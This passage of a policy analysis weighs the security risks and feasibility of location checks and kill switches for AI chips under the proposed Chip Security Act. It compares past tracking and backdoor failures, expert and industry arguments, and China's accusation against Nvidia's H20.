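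A theft of farm machinery more closely resembles chip diversion. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken equipment worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some of it to Chechnya. The dealer could track the machines by GPS and had them locked remotely, so the thieves couldn't start them. The thieves might still have sold them for parts or found someone to remove the locks. But the controls located and disabled stolen goods that had traveled more than 1,000 kilometers, which is what supporters of geofencing hope to do with chips. The event would also worry lawful foreign buyers, because the manufacturer could stop their machines too.

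### Why the record can't give a probability

Failures like these get far more attention than successes. A researcher who breaks a tracker can publish the result, and a journalist can write about it, but neither has much to report when a million trackers work normally. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems fail, and all 10 failures become public but only one of the 990 successes does. About 91 percent of the published cases would be failures, although only 1 percent of the systems failed.

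Some failures also stay hidden. The Vodafone intruders might have gone on listening for much longer if their own update hadn't interfered with text messages, and Salt Typhoon's victims took months or longer to notice the intrusions. These cases show that attackers can hijack dormant functions, steal signing keys and exploit trackers, but not how often this happens. Dividing the number of failures here by the number of systems would therefore give a misleading estimate of the risk for AI chips.

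The table compares each system with a location check that only reports and can't restrict the chip.

| System | What happened | Similar to chip tracking | Different from a report-only ping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Users could escape the escrow; outsiders gained no way to listen | A mandated feature had to resist the device's user | The block it sent could unlock private calls, and a receiver couldn't verify who had made it |
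| Vodafone Greece | Intruders tapped about 100 people through an unused function | A built-in function that the operator hadn't chosen | The function copied calls, and intruders could alter the exchange's code |
| Salt Typhoon | Hackers stole call records and some data about court-ordered requests | Sensitive records kept to satisfy the government | The hackers apparently entered through ordinary network flaws |
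| LoJack and LoJax | Spies altered copies of a tracking agent to stay on computers | A location agent supported by firmware | The agent could download and run programs without checking the server |
| Intel's Management Engine | Flaws allowed remote login or unsigned code | Firmware that owners can't easily remove | A much larger program, with remote control of the computer |
| MiCODUS trackers | Strangers could have located vehicles and cut their fuel | Location data from devices in many countries | A shut-off and a shared master password |
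| Connected cars and buses | Researchers took control of cars; a bus manufacturer could in theory stop its buses | Company servers and remote updates reach products after sale | The vehicles accept commands that affect how they run |
| Nvidia's certificates | Criminals signed Windows malware in Nvidia's name | The same manufacturer, and a similar reliance on signing keys | The keys signed Windows software, and apparently not GPU firmware |
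| Activation Lock | Thefts fell; some thieves evaded it and a few attackers locked owners out | A device proves its identity to a remote server | It can block a phone, but the owner chooses it and benefits from it |
| John Deere machinery | The dealer located stolen machines and had them locked | Tracking goods that someone moved across a border | It used GPS and a remote shut-off |

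## What security engineers, chipmakers and officials have said

No one can tell from the record of older systems how likely a chip tracker is to fail, so much of the public argument rests on expert judgment. Most of the people who have spoken about the Chip Security Act make chips, want the act to pass, or sell something that would help companies comply with it. Many of them know the technology well, but they often have different devices in mind.

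### "A gift to hackers and hostile actors"

The best-known objection came from David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, who wrote on the company's blog in August 2025 that embedding backdoors and kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Reber's job gives him a better view of Nvidia's firmware than almost any outside critic has, but also an interest in calming customers. Taipei Times reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, shortly after China's cyber regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors.

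In the NVIDIA post, Reber argues that a control wired into a chip is a single point of failure that the owner can't remove. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018, which governments and companies hurried to fix. He says the law wisely requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them.

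Reber makes a strong argument against a remote shut-off, where one stolen key could stop many machines. But his post is weak evidence against a location ping, because he doesn't discuss checking a chip's location. The closest passage is about phone-finding features, which he accepts as optional software under the user's control. His examples of machines at risk include CT scanners, self-driving cars and casino machines, which the June 2026 amendment doesn't cover because it applies only to products for data centers.

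The CAIS Action Fund answers each part of Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware". It says a backdoor is hidden access, whereas ping software would be documented and open to the owner. A kill switch turns a chip off, which ping software couldn't do. Spyware collects information without the user's consent, and a ping would reveal only a rough location. The first two answers are sound for software that only pings. The third is weaker, because an owner who can refuse the software only by not buying the chip hasn't consented in the usual sense. Reber's own standard was software that runs with the user's "knowledge and consent", and a mandated ping would meet only the knowledge requirement.

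The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the act, also replied to critics in *The Chip Security Act* (2025). It predicted that opponents would misrepresent the act as calling for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches, "when it does nothing of the kind." The foundation published this on July 18, 2025, three days after the date on the House draft that dropped the study of ways to "modify the functionality" of chips. Cotton's Senate bill still contained that study, which worried critics more than any other part of the bill. The foundation was right that neither text ordered a kill switch, but it did not mention the study.

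Supporters and opponents of location checks agree about shut-offs more than their slogans suggest. Tao Burga, who thinks location checks add no real attack surface, told Semiconductor Engineering that geofencing is "a very different thing." He said that whoever could shut down the chips might do so alone, even if the location data were inconsistent, and that dividing that power among several parties might still give outsiders a way to gain access to it. His view on this point is very close to the one in Reber's post.

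Critics and supporters of the act disagree about whether location tracking would lead to a kill switch, and a cosponsor's plans give the critics some support. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned two sets of rules from the start, one to locate chips and the other to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). In a talk later that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) again paired location checks with licenses that expire. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified license before it could connect. His plan would require a separate vote, so it doesn't make the present act a kill-switch law, but it shows that at least one of the act's backers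 openly wants that next step.

### A flaw that exposes or disables chips

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns more broadly that a flaw in the required mechanism could let attackers find or disable chips in the United States and allied countries. The Center has long opposed encryption backdoors. It bases its case on the text of the 2025 bills, the RAND and CNAS proposals and the history of the Clipper chip. It doesn't cite a test of ping software or quote an engineer who has examined it.

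The warning about exposed locations applies directly to location checks, including the simplest ones, while the warning about disabled chips mostly concerns kill switches. The Center does say that attackers could enter through the location mechanism and then disrupt a chip. But its claim that hackers could "render all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless" refers to the RAND and CNAS designs, though it could easily be misread as describing what a ping would allow.

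The Center reasons that American owners would be at risk because manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad. The June 2026 amendment excludes chips inside the United States, but that may not remove the risk entirely. If Nvidia maintained one version of its firmware for every market, American chips would also carry the ping code, perhaps switched off. Intruders in Vodafone's Greek network used a function that was likewise installed but switched off. If Nvidia maintained two versions, American owners would avoid the code, but Nvidia's engineers would have to test and patch both.

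The Center also expects tracking to slow AI development because chips would need extra components, more power and more processing. That could be true of new security hardware, but it seems implausible for a ping, which needs only an occasional signature. Even Tee and Happel's slow fingerprint program, run once a week, would use about 0.0005 percent of a GPU's time.

Joseph Hoefer goes further than the Center, writing in Tech Policy Press in May 2025 that any system for tracking chips would become "an immediate cybersecurity vulnerability." Hoefer is a government-relations strategist with experience in cybersecurity policy, not an engineer, and he makes little distinction between GPS receivers, location beacons and pings. He says that owners could route pings through proxy networks. A proxy can disguise an internet address, but it can't make a distant chip's signed reply arrive sooner. His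 fear that tracking would "broadcast sensitive locations" is better founded, because a stolen database could reveal where chips are, however their locations were collected.

In a December 2025 Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, software experts said that location verification was possible without compromising security. This only partly contradicts the Center, because the experts were describing what engineers could build, while the Center was worried about what companies might build under a legal deadline.

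### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The third objection is that the technology may not work. On March 3, 2026, John Neuffer, who heads the chipmakers' main American trade group, said that it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026)). The association's members include Nvidia and AMD, which would have to build the mechanisms and might lose sales over them, but would also know better than most whether they are feasible.

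Neuffer's words fit the original bills better than the later ones, since the House draft of July 2025 already accepted some checks that put nothing on the chip. Even for pings, his three adjectives aren't equally accurate, because the basic method isn't very new. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security. This is easier than an export check, however, because Google owns the buildings as well as the chips and has no reason to fake the chips' locations.

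The association's strongest objection is that the technology is "untested." The Foundation for American Innovation says a small team of generalist software engineers built the H100 ping prototype in a few weeks using off-the-shelf services. The foundation means this as encouragement, and it is good evidence that a basic version is easy to build. But a few weeks isn't long enough to find out how a system behaves when thousands of owners have a reason to cheat it. The foundation concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. Senator Tom Cotton, the act's chief Senate sponsor, made a similar concession in a March 2026 letter published by his office, writing that "no tool is foolproof."

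The claim that location verification is infeasible has much less support. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop." James Petrie, who has designed chip-licensing systems, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS researchers estimate that rolling out a firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and one IAPS estimate puts the shortest likely time at six months. Critics who estimate two or three years are referring to changes to the chip's architecture, which a ping probably doesn't need.

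Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the same thing. He described the conversations to MIT Technology Review in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. "They never put anything in writing," Foster said, but when the technical measures came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't reply to the magazine's request for comment.

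Foster is better qualified than most politicians to judge such an answer, because he worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips. But he is also a cosponsor who wants the act to pass, he doesn't name the people he spoke to, and there is no document to check. Still, his account is easy to believe, because Nvidia has since sold software that can indicate which country a chip is in. According to Foster, the representatives conceded that Nvidia could implement the measures, but he doesn't report them saying the measures were safe.

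Nvidia's credibility on smuggling has suffered. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Newsweek (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This is a reason to be wary when Nvidia says that tracking is unnecessary, but it has little bearing on whether Reber is right about kill switches.

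### Which devices the objections concern

The objections in the table come from critics of tracking, apart from Burga's. "Location check" means a ping that only reports.

| Objection | Who makes it | Does it apply to a location check? | Does it apply to a kill switch or geofence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A built-in control becomes a single point of failure | Reber | Only slightly; a flaw could expose data, but there is no control to seize | Yes |
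| Attackers could learn where sensitive chips are | Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Hoefer | Yes | Yes, if the system keeps location records |
| Attackers could disable chips | Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Only if they break out of the ping software into the server or firmware | Yes |
| Whoever controls the system could misuse it | Burga | Not in his view | Yes |
| Chips would need more parts and power | Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Hardly, if it runs as software | Possibly, depending on the design |
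| The technology is new and untested | Semiconductor Industry Association | Partly; prototypes exist, but no mandatory system | Yes, and more so |
| Foreign buyers would lose trust | Semiconductor Industry Association, Center for Cybersecurity Policy | Yes | Yes |

### The companies that sell location checks

In June 2026, six companies sent congressional leaders a letter supporting the act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis among them, and notes that these three would probably benefit from the act's requirements. The signers called the requirements "technically feasible" and "strategically necessary", and predicted that customers' greater confidence would bring chipmakers more sales and faster export approvals. Chipmakers, who object to the act, disagree with the prediction about their sales.

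GeoComply has relevant experience. It checks customers' locations for Amazon Prime Video, the betting company FanDuel and the BBC, and says its technology is on more than 200 million devices. Many of the people it checks want to appear to be somewhere else, so it has long practice in detecting faked locations. But a viewer in Spain who wants to watch a British program is a much weaker opponent than a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs, who may be able to open up a chip in a laboratory.

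GeoComply set out its technical case in *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper it published with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. The company admits that cable routes, congestion and data-center equipment can all make a chip look farther away than it is. But it calls the chip's private key "unextractable", which no one has shown to be true of an Nvidia GPU. It also says that having landmarks ping one another would stop attackers from compromising any single point in the network. These pings can reveal a landmark server that has moved or has a faulty clock, but not necessarily one that reports accurate times to its neighbors and false ones for a smuggler's chips.

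GeoComply, a vendor, claims its system is hard to fool, and its paper is almost entirely about evasion. The paper describes the method as "non-intrusive" but doesn't explain how it would keep an intruder out of a customer's server, which is the lawful owner's main concern.

### What independent engineers have said

Few independent engineers have commented publicly on the Chip Security Act itself. The best available substitutes are comments by engineers and academics on the underlying technology, usually with other uses in mind.

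Industry figures interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering hold different views, partly because they sell different products. Scott Best of Rambus thinks a chip could safely judge its own location if it authenticated the servers whose response times it measured. The measurement could then be part of the chip's startup process. Rambus sells security processors with the full networking software this would need. His design would give attackers much more code to probe than a chip that only signs a number. A chip that checks its location at startup would also need little modification to refuse to start.

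Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys is more pessimistic. He expects location tracking to need radio or network technology inside the device, huge amounts of software and a map of fixed wireless signals, and he thinks determined people could easily defeat it. He also says it would shorten battery life, which suggests he has portable devices in mind, since a data-center GPU has no battery. His doubts are reasonable for a chip that listens for nearby wifi, but less so for a system in which a landmark server times the chip's signed reply.

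Cost estimates for cheap chips are also a poor guide to costs for AI chips. In 2020, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon studied what it would take to embed location tracking using secure rooms at a subcontractor's factory. He found that it would raise the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5, and Infineon gave up the idea. An extra $3 would add 0.01 percent to the price of a $30,000 GPU.

Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes test equipment, warns that someone might extract the identifying secrets from a chip that a data center has scrapped and use them to impersonate a CPU or GPU. Attackers could use these old keys to practice defeating location checks, and a regulator might still accept some of them. To prevent this, owners would need to report retired chips, and the manufacturer would need to cancel the chips' certificates.

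Academic hardware-security researchers, including Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu and Stjepan Picek, helped write the survey by O'Gara and colleagues on building checks into AI chips. They think such checks could support responsible AI development, but they list many ways to attack them and take no position on the act. Their coauthors include Petrie and Gabriel Kulp, who have both proposed licensing designs, so the group isn't neutral about the general idea.

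Interviews that Baker and colleagues at RAND held with 18 experts may be the most useful testimony for judging new firmware. Hardware-security academics told them that chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Baker and colleagues add that when they wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no bug bounty program, a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. Companies with one seldom offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. One of the academics said that security researchers had broken the protections of every hardware security module they had got hold of.

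Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware flaws it discovered in 2024. That could mean Intel's internal team is very good, or that too few outsiders are looking. Intel's Jerry Bryant says the company "actively encourages and studies external security research" and feeds the results into its designs (Bryant (2026), in *Breaking the Root of Trust*). Both accounts could be true, because a company can learn a lot from attacks that outsiders publish without hiring them to attack a chip before it goes on sale.

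For a tracking mandate, independent testing would matter most before sale, because outside researchers often find a flaw only after owners are running the product. Reber says that security requires "independent validation." If the RAND experts are right, his industry often falls short of that, which weakens both sides' arguments. It makes Nvidia's assurances about its existing firmware less comforting, but it is also a reason to distrust any ping feature that Nvidia writes in a hurry. The experts do see some improvement elsewhere, as breaking the software locks on iPhones was common in the early 2010s and is now much harder.

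### China's accusation against the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

The regulator published very little evidence. It said American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked to Cotton's May 2025 bill. It also cited unnamed American AI experts. According to some English-language reports, the experts revealed that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and can be shut down remotely. But in fuller translations, such as those in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* and heise online's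 *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the experts said that the technologies for tracking and remote shutdown are "mature."

That is a much weaker claim, because a technology can be ready to use without being present in a particular chip. American think tanks had by then published several plans for both functions, and the regulator may have had those plans in mind. It hasn't shown that the H20 contained either function. It didn't publish a laboratory test, suspicious code or a recording of the chip sending its location.

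Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them." The denial is credible, if only because the discovery of a backdoor would severely damage Nvidia's business. China accounted for $17 billion of its sales, or 13 percent of the total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. But outsiders can't easily confirm the denial, because so much of Nvidia's security firmware is closed.

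Independent opinion leaned toward Nvidia. Schneier, a well-known security expert, posted the news on his blog without endorsing the accusation. One of his readers quoted Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, who was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement lacked detail. Other readers pointed out that a GPU usually doesn't handle its own network connection, so a remote command would have to get through the server first. They also suggested that anyone who believed the accusation could grind down sample chips layer by layer and look for extra circuits. These points are sensible, and the people making them had no visible stake, but none of them had examined an H20.

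### How suspicion alone affects buyers

A buyer doesn't have to believe an accusation to act on it. Suppose a ministry is choosing between 1,000 American GPUs for $30 million and a rival's equivalent for $33 million. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a foreign government could and would shut the American chips down, at a cost to the ministry of $100 million. The expected loss is

0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

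which is more than the $3 million it would save. The ministry would sensibly buy the rival's chips, although it thinks the accusation is probably false. These figures are invented, and a real buyer would also have doubts about the rival. A country worried about Washington's influence over an Nvidia chip may not be happier about Beijing's influence over a Huawei one.

The H20 accusation also coincided with a real US proposal. On the day Nvidia published Reber's post, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to help locate chips. Taipei Times reports that he hadn't personally discussed the idea with Nvidia or AMD. A Chinese buyer who fully accepted Nvidia's denial could still worry about future chips or a firmware update to the H20. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes that an update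 could locate GPUs already abroad, which gives such buyers another reason to worry.

It is hard to say how much business this costs Nvidia, because sales figures don't separate its effect from other causes. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to the company that year if it could sell competitive products there, Fortune (2025) later reported. But American export rules were limiting what Nvidia could sell, and Chinese officials were pursuing an antitrust case against it. Chinese authorities also want local companies to make more of the country's AI chips, so they had reason to discourage purchases whether or not the H20 worried them.

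*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary in DQ India, argues that who imposes a requirement matters as much as what it requires. Companies have good commercial reasons to verify locations, it says, but a government mandate would create an "impression" of deepening American control over AI technology. CSIS also warns that a badly calibrated law could erode the trust American chipmakers depend on. However, the distinction between a company's rule and a government's is getting harder to maintain, because Nvidia now requires cloud providers abroad to use monitoring software and Huang has promised to share information with Washington.

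Supporters reply that buyers should compare a tracked chip with the chip they could get otherwise. The CAIS Action Fund argues that if Washington can't tell where chips go, it will block shipments to whole regions with a smuggling problem, and customers there will turn to other suppliers anyway. This is a good argument for a cloud company in Malaysia, which has recently come under stricter licensing rules and might gladly accept location tracking for easier terms. It is less persuasive for a buyer in a trusted country who can already get untracked chips. The act also doesn't promise easier terms, so the Malaysian company would be relying on Commerce to grant them.

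A mandate would also make it harder for Nvidia to answer future accusations like China's. In 2025 Nvidia could deny both that its chips could be tracked and that they could be shut down remotely. If the law required its chips to respond to location checks, the tracking claim would be true, and Nvidia would have to convince buyers that the same closed firmware contained no way to shut the chips down.
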